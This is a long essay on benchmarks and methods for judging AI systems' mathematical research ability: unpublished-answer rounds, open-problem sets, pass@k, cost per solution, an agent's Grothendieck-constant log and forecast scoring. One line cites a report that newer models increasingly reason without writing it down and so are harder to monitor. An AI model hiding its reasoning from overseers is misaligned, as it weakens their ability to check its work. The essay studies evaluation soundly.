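The invariant subspace problem avoids some of these complications. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a (complex, separable) Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, likewise maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that has no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it.

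Here the machine seems to have found the central idea itself. The answer is a counterexample, but Gluskin's case shows that this doesn't count against it. The obvious comparison is with Per Enflo and Charles Read, who built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s. If the new operator is a clever adjustment of theirs, it fits Gowers's picture of wide knowledge and persistence. If it works for a reason that nobody in the field had considered, and others can use that reason on different problems, it would be a serious candidate to pass his test. Specialists have had only a few days to study the paper, but five pages are much easier to analyze than 76,000 lines of code.

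## Problem sets that control for recall and selective reporting

Recall and selective reporting can both make an AI system look better at mathematics than it is, and researchers have designed several kinds of problem set to control for them.

Recall was mistaken for problem solving in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found papers containing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. This was a good literature search, but not evidence that GPT-5 could have solved the problems itself.

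Correcting for selective reporting requires a denominator, such as the roughly 4,000 problems that Leech and colleagues set against OpenAI's 372 results. We also need to know which problems the denominator includes, because the success rate depends heavily on who chose them and how. *Bolzano* (2026) describes an automated system that extracts open problems from papers and spends a fixed number of rounds on each. Using GPT-5.5 and four rounds per problem, the system solved 90 of 1,600 problems (5.6%) from preprints in combinatorics and algorithms, but only 4 of 420 (1%) from a theoretical computer science conference.

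### Problems with unpublished answers

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses questions from its contributors' own research that they have answered but not yet published. In February 2026 it posted ten questions, each of which had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could take part, and nobody checked how participants got their answers. OpenAI said that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts. Keeping the answers secret didn't fully rule out recall, since two of them were already in the literature. The organisers had always described the round as an experiment and not a benchmark.

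*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) was much stricter than the first round. Mathematicians were asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight and have an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors could show a problem to an AI system only if the provider kept no data. They tried each candidate on several strong models for up to 30 minutes. This eliminated two candidates, because a model reduced one to a published result and found a reference that nearly answered the other. The models solved none of the final ten. Contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard the problem was.

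The organisers ran four systems themselves. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours, some internet access and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times: one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus (ProofCouncil), one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Thirty specialists then refereed the 39 solutions under random animal names, with two or three referees per solution. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were.

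Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. The systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. They tended to treat routine steps carefully but gloss over the hardest ones.

Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to make a Möbius band, which settled a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he posed a variant with triangulated strips whose triangles can stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He said in advance that he expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the variant fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might need years. He would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof. Two of them also copied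 his labels without citing the paper.

Keeping an answer unpublished prevents a system from recalling it, but the technique for finding it may still be in the training data. Schwartz's problem tested whether a system could recognise a relevant proof and adapt it to a new setting. That takes some judgement, but much less than finding the proof would.

In another problem, several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The question is for which p the heads weigh at least p in total with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This fails for p = 0.4 because, with three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, which has probability 0.352. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, considered their main idea to be a link with a known conjecture about sums of real numbers, which let them prove the inequality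 for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the link, even though the central tool in its own proof was a version of that conjecture. But it proved the inequality for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6, a family that appears to be new, and the referees judged the mathematics genuinely novel. A grader looking only for the contributors' insight would have missed this result.

How long a problem took people did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. Larry Guth's geometry problem took him about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random differential equations took a team of specialists four to five weeks, but one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

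On 14 October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third round, which had ten new problems and negative marks for wrong answers. ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than in June. Astra's whole run cost $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores as four for the academic harness MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege, which declined to answer five problems, and zero for Humanize, which uses an open-weight model. The three highest-scoring systems were the only ones with web search, but they were also the only ones using GPT-6 Astra, so the effect of searching can't be separated from the effect of the model.

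*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The two extra problems therefore aren't a clean measure of progress either. The best system also scores nine out of ten, so the test can show little further improvement.

First Proof deliberately leaves out the choice of question. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process that explains how they change. First Proof starts after that kind of work is finished. In June the organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Some of the problems begin with "Prove that", so the solver knows the statement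 is true.

### Problems that nobody has solved

The answer to a problem can't leak if nobody knows it. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, grew from a pilot of 14 problems to 50 in July 2026. Each problem is to find an object or algorithm that nobody has found but that a computer can check. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can compare every pair of rows almost instantly, but there are more than 10^134,000 ways to fill the grid with +1s and −1s.

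Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board reviewed them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts them into tiers by how much a solution would matter:

| Tier | Standard |
| --- | --- |
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output |
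| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know |

Epoch AI gives each model four runs per problem, with a million output tokens per run and access to Python, a command line and web search. It reports no percentage scores, and it retires a problem once someone solves it. Failures are hard to interpret because some of the problems may have no solution that the checking program could accept. Epoch AI guesses that this is true of between 10% and 40% of them.

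Epoch AI's launch post, *FrontierMath*, describes the benchmark as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems are. It also lists in advance what would make a solution less impressive, such as an existing result that already contained most of it, or a company having used a month of supercomputer time on a search. Adapting known results in new ways doesn't make a solution less impressive, since much of mathematical research consists of that.

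Even with these precautions, Epoch AI has had to revise its judgements. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs from the "moderately interesting" tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Will Brian, who had contributed the problem, planned to write up the solution for publication. In July Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough. The removal may have been fair, but it is easier to judge a problem unimportant after AI has solved it.

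Deciding who solved a problem has been just as hard. One problem in the "major advance" tier was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the Mathieu group M₂₃ as their symmetry group. People working with AI solved it in August, and one of them said that drawing a sharp line between the human and machine reasoning would probably be impossible. Epoch AI first credited the humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which had come from three people and Claude. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

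Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. Bloom, a member of the editorial board, compares existing mathematics to a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. He says in Epoch AI's commentary that AI has been very good at filling the gaps, and asks whether it can also push the boundary outwards. He doesn't think a score can answer this. People will have to read the solutions and see whether the methods solve other problems, which is close to the standard Gowers set with the cap-set proof.

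The format also excludes most theorems. Dan Romik, another board member, noted that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify for the benchmark but a proof would not. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark without this restriction, in which models must prove or disprove 68 open problems, selected by Bloom and stated in Lean, within a fixed budget. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses proofs in ordinary language, which reviewers judge without reference solutions. The reviewers judged on average that GPT-6 Astra had solved 14% of the benchmark's 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, while no other system reached 8%.

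### Many small conjectures

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests models on many lesser-known problems instead of a few famous ones. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains thousands of open conjectures, most of which have probably received little attention. George Tsoukalas and colleagues had Google's model Gemini pick 500 that looked interesting but not famous and translate them into Lean, and the benchmark uses 492 of these. A model resolves a conjecture by submitting a Lean proof of the statement or its negation, so a computer can do all the grading.

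Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%) with one attempt at each and a limit of $50 per attempt. Its successes cost $10 each on average. A more elaborate system that Tsoukalas's team had built for the purpose had resolved 44. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 with a limit of $200. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. One would expect such slow, steady gains from a search that keeps trying, but they could also arise because longer proofs cost more.

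The successes are very different from one another. Benoit Cloitre had conjectured in 2003 that the number of nonempty subsets of {1, …, n} with a whole-number average is very close to

(2ⁿ⁺¹/n)(1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵).

One of the two models proved it for $33, with an argument that covers every large n. A counterexample disproved Zhi-Wei Sun's 2013 conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many of the numbers 2ᵏ − k, starting from k = 1, are needed before every remainder on division by n has appeared. Sun proposed that this count is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. At n = 550,172 the count is at least 17,135,927, while 2(p − 1) is at most 17,135,926.

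At the other extreme is a $3 "proof" that a sequence matches one printed in an article's figure. The Lean version defined the printed sequence as a copy of the first, so the claim was true by definition. Adamczewski did not recheck the translations and expects some to be wrong.

In one experiment, Adamczewski gave the models 476,000 mathematics papers to search, and their scores did not rise. This doesn't show that the models were working things out instead of relying on the literature, because the papers date from 2022 or earlier and the models had probably absorbed much of their content in training. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no references, so there may have been little to find. The models may also have had more trouble writing proofs in Lean than thinking of them. With 100 conjectures, the standard error is about five percentage points, which could hide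 a modest benefit. The experiment suggests that looking things up was not the main obstacle, but it can't show how the models would do without the literature they had learned from.

OEIS Open prevents one kind of recall well, because the models' training data ended before Tsoukalas's team published its proofs. It provides very little evidence about choosing good problems. Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures, and a language model selected them partly because they looked suitable for automated proof.

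### A random sample of conjectures

Curated problem sets reflect their curators' taste. To avoid this, in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, used language models to filter out those already settled, and drew one from each of 200 randomly chosen papers. They tried a series of models, giving each later model only the conjectures that the previous one had left unresolved. The median cost was under $2 per conjecture in every pass.

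The models produced 70 purported counterexamples and 55 purported proofs, covering 62.5% of the sample. In a separate check by models, 84% of these solutions passed. No expert verified them, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the figures as rates of solved problems.

They also asked how new each counterexample was. An "off-the-shelf" object is on specialists' standard list of things to try. A "standard construction" modifies such objects in the usual ways. A "nontrivial modification" uses known ingredients but requires a non-obvious choice. A "genuinely novel" object cannot be reduced to known ingredients.

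| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs | Counterexamples | Novelty of the counterexamples that passed the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | About 60% off-the-shelf, the rest standard constructions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | About 60% off-the-shelf, the rest standard constructions |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | Five of six nontrivial modifications |

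None of the counterexamples received the top grade. Only five of the nearly 60 that passed the check went beyond standard constructions, which fits Gowers's description of systems that have learned the standard examples and try them all.

The grades are weak evidence because a new instance of the model that found each object also graded it. The grader therefore changed along with the solver, so the higher creativity grades in the last row may mean that GPT-6 Astra Pro found cleverer objects or that it graded its own work more generously. The conjectures were also harder by then, since two models had already failed on them. Using one grader for all three passes would have removed the effect of changing graders, and using specialists would have been better still.

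Some counterexamples involved little mathematics. The trivial group, which has one element, disproved a conjecture in number theory, and a graph with a single point disproved another conjecture. The people who stated these conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. This may help explain why counterexamples made up more than half of the solutions here, compared with about a fifth of AI results on the most discussed open problems. A conjecture in a recent preprint may never have been tested, while a famous one has usually survived many attempts to disprove it.

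Recall was a problem here too. Nine proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, although in three cases the model gave an independent argument. The first model could search the web and did so a median of 18 times per conjecture. Jenne and colleagues switched search off for the other two models because some answers seemed more like literature reviews than attempts to solve the problem.

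### Tasks generated for the test

A generator can produce problems that no one has seen. *ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) uses one to test whether an AI model can invent an infinite structure that meets a given specification. The problems are about sets with a single operation ◇, which combines any two elements into a third. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Every law holds in a set with just one element, so the question is whether a given law also holds in some larger set, called a nontrivial model.

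Some laws have no nontrivial finite model. An example is

x = y ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)))).

Suppose that it holds in a finite set, and fix y and z. Combining x ◇ (z ◇ y) with y on the left three times recovers x, so the map that takes x to x ◇ (z ◇ y) is injective, meaning that it never sends two different elements to the same place. An injective map from a finite set to itself also reaches every element, so combining with y on the left three times is the inverse of this map. Combining with y on the left once is therefore injective for every y.

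If we replace z by another element z′, the law still gives x, so we can cancel the three y's and then the x, which leaves z ◇ y = z′ ◇ y. A product therefore doesn't depend on its left-hand element. In particular, x ◇ (z ◇ y) doesn't depend on x. Since the law recovers x from this product, the set can have only one element.

The argument fails for infinite sets. Adding 1 to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … is injective but never reaches 0. So a law like this might still have an infinite model, and no search through finite sets could find it.

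Each ALPS problem is a law with a machine-checked proof that it has no nontrivial finite model. The solver must either prove that the law forces all elements to be equal or describe an infinite model. The description is a finite list of equations, and a theorem-proving program checks that they imply the law without forcing all elements to be equal.

Xie and colleagues first ran eight configurations of conventional theorem provers on 4,141 laws that had survived an earlier screening. The provers resolved 2.2% of the laws with 30 seconds per configuration, and another 0.6% with ten minutes. Xie and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the lack of a method, not a lack of computing power. This conclusion is a little too strong, since ten minutes is not much computing time, and every law that the provers resolved after the first 30 seconds turned out to have only the one-element model. Some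 of the remaining laws may just need long proofs.

The language models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The strongest, o3, succeeded on 14% of the proof problems and none of the constructions. These figures are a poor comparison of deduction and invention because they come from very different laws. The 14% is 9 of 63 easy laws, with helpful lemmas supplied, and a simple search program solves each of the 63 in under five seconds. The constructions were for 25 laws that no theorem prover had solved, and o3 couldn't prove anything about those laws either. A fairer comparison would use the 262 laws for which the provers had already found infinite models.

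The way o3 failed is more informative. In 23 of its 25 final answers, the equations implied the law only because they forced all elements to be equal.

All three models date from the first half of 2025. AI systems have since found infinite objects that are much harder to invent, including the non-sofic group in August 2026 and the operator without an invariant subspace in December. The zero on constructions therefore doesn't measure what current systems can do, and the test would be worth repeating with them. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can tell which structures are worth inventing, since mathematicians have no particular interest in most of these laws.

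OMEGA, a 2025 benchmark by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, controls which generated problems models are trained on and tests them on others that differ in a specific way. Training on such problems helped Qwen models considerably with exploratory generalization, which means using a known skill on a more complex problem of the same kind. It helped to a limited extent with compositional generalization, which means combining skills that the model learned separately. It helped hardly at all with transformative generalization, which means switching to an unfamiliar strategy because the usual one works badly.

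These categories come closer to separating known techniques from new ideas than a success rate does. But the Qwen models had learned a great deal of mathematics before the experiment, so a strategy missing from the practice problems was not necessarily new to them. And since people chose the better strategies for OMEGA's transformative problems, those problems test whether a model can find an idea that someone has already had.

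### Models that have not read the literature

Restricting a model's training data could separate insight from knowledge more cleanly, and Gowers's suggested experiments with weaker models would do this. If a model trained on the basics of a field but not its specialist papers still found a proof that depended on an idea from those papers, it could not have copied the idea. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on less material may also reason less well.

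Some benchmarks select problems by date. RealMath, as Abouzaid and colleagues describe it, takes questions only from papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. This keeps the answers out of the training data, but not the older techniques. Excluding a technique would require training a model only on text from before the technique existed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a version of this for physics, which would test whether a model trained on nothing written after 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

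The cap-set problem would suit such an experiment, because its 2016 solution used ingredients that specialists already knew. If a model trained only on earlier text found the polynomial argument, recall could not explain it, and the number of attempts it needed would indicate how much it had searched. Training a good enough model on old text alone would be difficult and expensive, and even a few pages from after 2016 could spoil the test. Current methods also train models on exercises and solutions written by newer models, which could reintroduce the idea without anyone noticing.

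## Judging a statement or an approach before there is a proof

Gowers uses the word "nose" for a mathematician's ability to tell that an approach is getting somewhere long before it succeeds. He doubts that language models can do this yet, mostly because of his own conversations with ChatGPT. When he discusses an open problem with its 5.6 Pro model, the approaches it suggests often sound promising until he thinks about them carefully. Its responses also often end with a statement that it hasn't answered the question but has reduced it to a much narrower and more precise one. These reductions sound like progress, but after five of them the problem can be no closer to a solution.

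Reducing a problem to another one is easy, but it is harder to tell whether the reduction removes any of the difficulty. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is enough to prove this for even numbers that aren't twice a prime, because 2p = p + p. The new problem is narrower but just as difficult.

Gowers gives two reasons why training may not teach a model to sense which approaches are promising. One is that models learn from finished papers, which leave out how mathematicians found the proofs. A paper presents the approach that worked and hardly ever the others that looked just as good at first. Eduardo Sontag also finds that the literature preserves remarkably little about why plausible arguments fail. Sontag sometimes made deliberate mistakes in class to teach students why such arguments fail.

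Human students can't read about abandoned approaches either, but Gowers points out that they learn much of their craft by doing research. AI models get some similar practice when they are trained on their own attempts at problems, but that training depends on scoring the results. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, point out that automatic scoring works well for problems with a checkable answer, while a research project that lasts weeks gives very little feedback.

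Gowers's other reason is that models have less need for a sense of which approaches are promising. A fast model with wide knowledge can often succeed without choosing its branches of the search tree well, so rewarding it only for success does little to teach it to choose better. Gowers suggests also penalising a model in training for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature.

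He doesn't rule out a nose emerging anyway, perhaps within a year or two. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, is more confident and expects AI to match or surpass the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon".

### How much pruning saves

Suppose a proof takes 12 steps, with 10 options at each step, only one of them right. There are 10¹² possible paths. A solver that keeps only 2 options at each step has 2¹² = 4,096 paths left. If examining a path takes 5,000 tokens, the pruned search uses about 20 million tokens and the full search uses five quadrillion.

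Pruning only helps if the right option survives. A solver that picked its two options at random would keep the whole solution about once in 244 million searches. If the right option survives each cut with probability 0.95, the solution survives all 12 cuts with probability 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, so the solver still discards the proof almost half the time. Keeping three options at each step might raise these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.89, but it would leave 531,441 paths, about 130 times as many.

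A solver with poor judgement can appear to have good judgement if it gets enough attempts. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. Repetition doesn't help a solver that discards the right option for the same reason every time. The 300 attempts also produce, on average, three correct proofs and 297 failures. Lean can sort these with little effort if the proofs are formal, but people may have to read proofs written in ordinary language.

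### Success against attempts and cost

The usual way to measure the effect of repetition is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, a tester runs n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. The estimate is the share of all possible choices of k attempts that include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

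C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k = 5, then 56 of the 252 choices contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. (The shortcut of treating 2/10 as the true success rate gives 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 and is too low on average.) The tester then averages the estimates over all problems.

The way pass@k grows with k is more informative than any single value. For example, one system might have a 1% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while another might always solve the same 30% of the problems and never solve the others.

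| Attempts (k) | Searcher | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% |
| 300 | 95% | 30% |

A tester who reported only the last row would rank the searcher far above the specialist. Real systems fall in between. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini solved about 11% of the problems in a single run of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's older benchmark of expert-level problems with known answers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a score of 20% with eight tries. With the same 11% chance on every problem, the model would have solved about 61% in eight tries. The 11% and 20% figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the model's chances of success were evidently concentrated mostly on a small set of problems.

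A system could score high on the first attempt because it has good judgement or because it remembers the answers. The amount of work in an "attempt" also varies. An agent that runs for a day can try fifty approaches and drop all but one, and the tester will record one attempt and one success.

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the AI systems of the time could probably resolve some mildly interesting conjectures at "pass at 1 million or something like that". Litt expected a model with more computing time to try more things rather than have better ideas. But Litt also thought that a new technique might arguably be a hundred known things put together, and that having a good idea usually takes months of thinking about a problem. If so, some of what people experience as judgement may come from a long search they don't remember.

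Cost per solution also takes into account the work inside each attempt, provided it includes the failures. Adamczewski's figure of $10 per success on OEIS Open rises to as much as $127 if every failed attempt used its full $50 limit. Failures add more to the cost on harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each of five AI systems up to $300 per problem on 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), so each solution could have cost up to about $10,000. Earlier that year, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Luong and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google's agent Aletheia, tried on 700 open problems, settled four open questions autonomously.

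A low cost per solution suggests that a system wastes little effort, but the cost also falls when a company cuts its prices or someone picks easier problems, and it is lowest when the system recalls a proof. Comparing systems on the same unsolved problems, and counting tokens as well as dollars, avoids the first two difficulties.

### What the written reasoning shows

Testers can also read what a model writes while it works. In 2025 Epoch AI had mathematicians examine o3-mini's raw reasoning on FrontierMath problems. The model questioned its own steps at length, caught many of its errors, and backtracked until it found an approach that worked. The mathematicians found that it knew a great deal but tended to guess general rules from a few cases, and that it showed little precision or creativity. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AI solutions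 to that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems that the systems solved needed only straightforward methods, and the systems failed to solve the one that most needed creativity.

Those models are long out of date, and in 2026 the reports come mainly from mathematicians using newer models in their own research. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) describes asking a model to prove a statement by a suggested approach. The model returned a proof in four steps. The first contained a small, useful observation that was new to Pixton, but the other three relied on very believable lemmas whose justifications were sketchy or wrong. Pixton spent a few days trying to understand and repair these three steps, then gave up and found a better argument to replace them all. Keeping the observation and ignoring the rest would have saved Pixton those days.

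The lemmas were plausible enough to fool an expert for days, so the model had some sense of what a proof might look like. But it showed no sense of which of its own steps were weak. Pixton finds models good at checking whether a statement has an easy proof or counterexample, but they seem to have trouble with open-ended requests such as "come up with a good formula for X".

Hofer (2026), in *The Mathematician Leads*, reports something similar from a project in symplectic and contact topology. Hofer had spent about two years working out the project's general outline without AI. Hofer writes that a model may excel when the framework is already visible but lose direction while the formulation and the relevant structures are still changing.

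Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### Whether models have a picture of the whole problem

In early 2026 Przemek Chojecki, who compiled *UnsolvedMath*, a collection of 1,146 open problems, concluded that models lacked a "global mental picture". A solver without one might handle each step well and still lose track of what the steps were for. Only a long project exposes this weakness, and Li and colleagues have published an unusually detailed account of such a project.

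Their system worked on Grothendieck's constant from 16 June to 24 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and later GPT-5.6 Sol, chose what to try and did the mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Code ran the computations. The run took about 240 sessions and cost about $5,400 in fees for the reasoning model. The people in charge sent about 40 directives.

Grothendieck's constant comes from comparing two versions of a puzzle. In the first, each row and each column of a table of numbers is given a sign, +1 or −1, and every entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column. The aim is to choose the signs that make the total as large as possible, which is hard for big tables. The second version replaces the signs with arrows of length 1, in any number of dimensions, and the product of two signs with the cosine of the angle between two arrows. This version is much easier to solve, but its best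 total can be larger than the best total with signs. For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best total is 2 with signs and 2√2 with arrows, about 1.41 times as much. Grothendieck's constant is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds for any table. At the start of the run, mathematicians knew that it lay between about 1.677 and 1.782.

Upper bounds come from recipes for turning arrows back into signs. A better recipe gives a smaller upper bound, so the system began by looking for better ones. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ways around an obstacle, and all six failed because suppressing an unwanted term also weakened the term it needed. The system recorded each failure and started on a seventh variation.

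At that point, the operators told it to try to prove that every recipe faces this obstacle. Such a theorem would be valuable because Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had proved that recipes of this family can give upper bounds as close as one likes to the true constant. A recipe of quality γ gives an upper bound of π/(2γ), so if no recipe can have a quality above Γ, the constant must be at least π/(2Γ). The directive contained no new mathematics, and the original problem statement had already suggested the idea.

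The system soon proved a limit for two-dimensional recipes, but the argument needed a limit for every dimension and for mixtures of recipes. In fourteen of the sessions between 32 and 51, it reduced the general case to a smaller lemma, proved the lemma in a special setting, and stored the result as apparent progress. This closely resembles the series of reductions that Gowers complained about.

The operators stepped in again and asked for several sessions of theory alone. Session 55 identified the recurring mistake, and session 56 found the way out. The system looked for a straight-line inequality between two numbers, b₁ and b₃, that partly describe a recipe. If two recipes satisfy such an inequality, so does any mixture of them, which was the step that had kept failing. It then proved

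b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6,

which gives Γ = 11/12 and shows that the constant is at least 6π/11, about 1.714. The previous lower bound had barely moved in four decades. Experts judged central steps of the work novel.

Li and colleagues conclude that the system was exceptionally strong at carrying out a plan and much less reliable at choosing one. It could usually step back and look for a common pattern when told to, but it didn't do so on its own when it needed to. So the weakness Chojecki described was still visible last summer, though it was milder than the phrase suggests, since in session 55 the system did produce a picture of the whole project when asked. Similarly, one of the people who found the M₂₃ polynomial with AI told Epoch AI that some of the most important decisions were mathematical judgements by the human collaborators.

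Some of the apparent bad judgement in the log was bad record-keeping that would have misled even a mathematician with excellent intuition. In session 4 the system built a fast calculator and warned that its results were safe only for exploration. Later summaries left out the warning, and in session 44 the system recorded a new upper bound that relied on the calculator. The system had proved a criterion in session 8 that would have ruled out this bound, but another summary omitted it. The bound went uncorrected for 25 days.

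This was one run on one problem, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used. We also can't tell from the log what would have happened without the operators; the system might have abandoned the seventh variation by itself a week later. One could test this by restarting it several times from the notes of session 17, sometimes with no directive and sometimes with only a general reminder to look for a common cause whenever several attempts fail. If the reminder were enough, sending it on a timer could make up for much of the judgement the system lacked. Repeating the experiment with newer models would show whether they still lack that judgement, as long as they hadn't seen the published proof.

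### Dead ends and half-finished approaches

A log like this lets us estimate the share of effort a system spends on dead ends. The six failed recipes and fourteen sessions of special cases make up 20 of the 57 sessions before the proof came together, or about 35%. A low share would suggest that a system drops bad approaches early, but it could also mean that the system avoids risky ideas or already knows the answer.

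A more serious problem is that the six failures lower the score even though they provided the evidence that led to the theorem. A system that gave up on recipes after the second failure would have scored better but had less reason to suspect a general obstacle. Nobody could have known in session 17 that the failures would be useful. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in assessing research judgement, which requires "crediting good choices before their payoff is known".

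A tester who already knows which of several approaches to a problem worked can cut off the notes for each at a similar point, before the outcome is clear, and ask a model to rank the approaches by their chance of success. The score is the share of pairs, each with one success and one failure, that the model orders correctly. With three successes and five failures there are 15 such pairs, so ordering 12 correctly scores 80%. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

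A high score would be more direct evidence of intuition than solving a problem would be, because the model has to judge an approach without trying the others. But it might recognise the successful approach from a published paper, or choose it because its notes are longer and more confidently written. A strong model might also finish the proof before answering. Using unpublished problems, rewriting the notes in one style and tightly limiting thinking time would reduce these risks.

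The tester would also have to decide what counts as a failure. An approach that one person abandoned might have worked with another month of effort, so approaches with a known obstruction, such as the six recipes, are safer to use. Papers rarely describe abandoned approaches, but research agents now record them, which gives testers more material.

### Putting a probability on a conjecture

Judging whether a statement is true is a different skill from judging how to prove it (Goldbach's conjecture is easy to believe and hard to prove). Truth is also easier to score. A tester asks for the probability that a conjecture is true, waits until someone settles it, and compares the forecast with the result. The Brier score is the average squared error:

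B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of conjectures, pᵢ is the forecast for conjecture i, and oᵢ is 1 if the conjecture turns out true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives four conjectures probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first two are true and the others false. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, so the score is 0.125. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

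A forecaster who believes that a conjecture is true with probability p but reports q expects a squared error of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q = p, so exaggerating increases the expected error.

A forecaster can still score well by knowing how often conjectures of a certain kind are true. If 80% of the conjectures in a set are true, a forecaster who says 0.8 every time scores 0.16 without reading any of them. In Jenne and colleagues' random sample, where 44% of the purported solutions were proofs, the same forecaster would have scored about 0.38. A model should therefore have to beat the best constant forecast for the set.

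An AI's judgment should also be compared with that of specialists, who are sometimes confidently wrong. In 1977 Jean-Louis Krivine proved an upper bound of about 1.782 on Grothendieck's constant and conjectured that this was the exact value. Four mathematicians disproved the conjecture in 2011. Anyone who had given it a probability of 0.9 would have had a squared error of 0.81.

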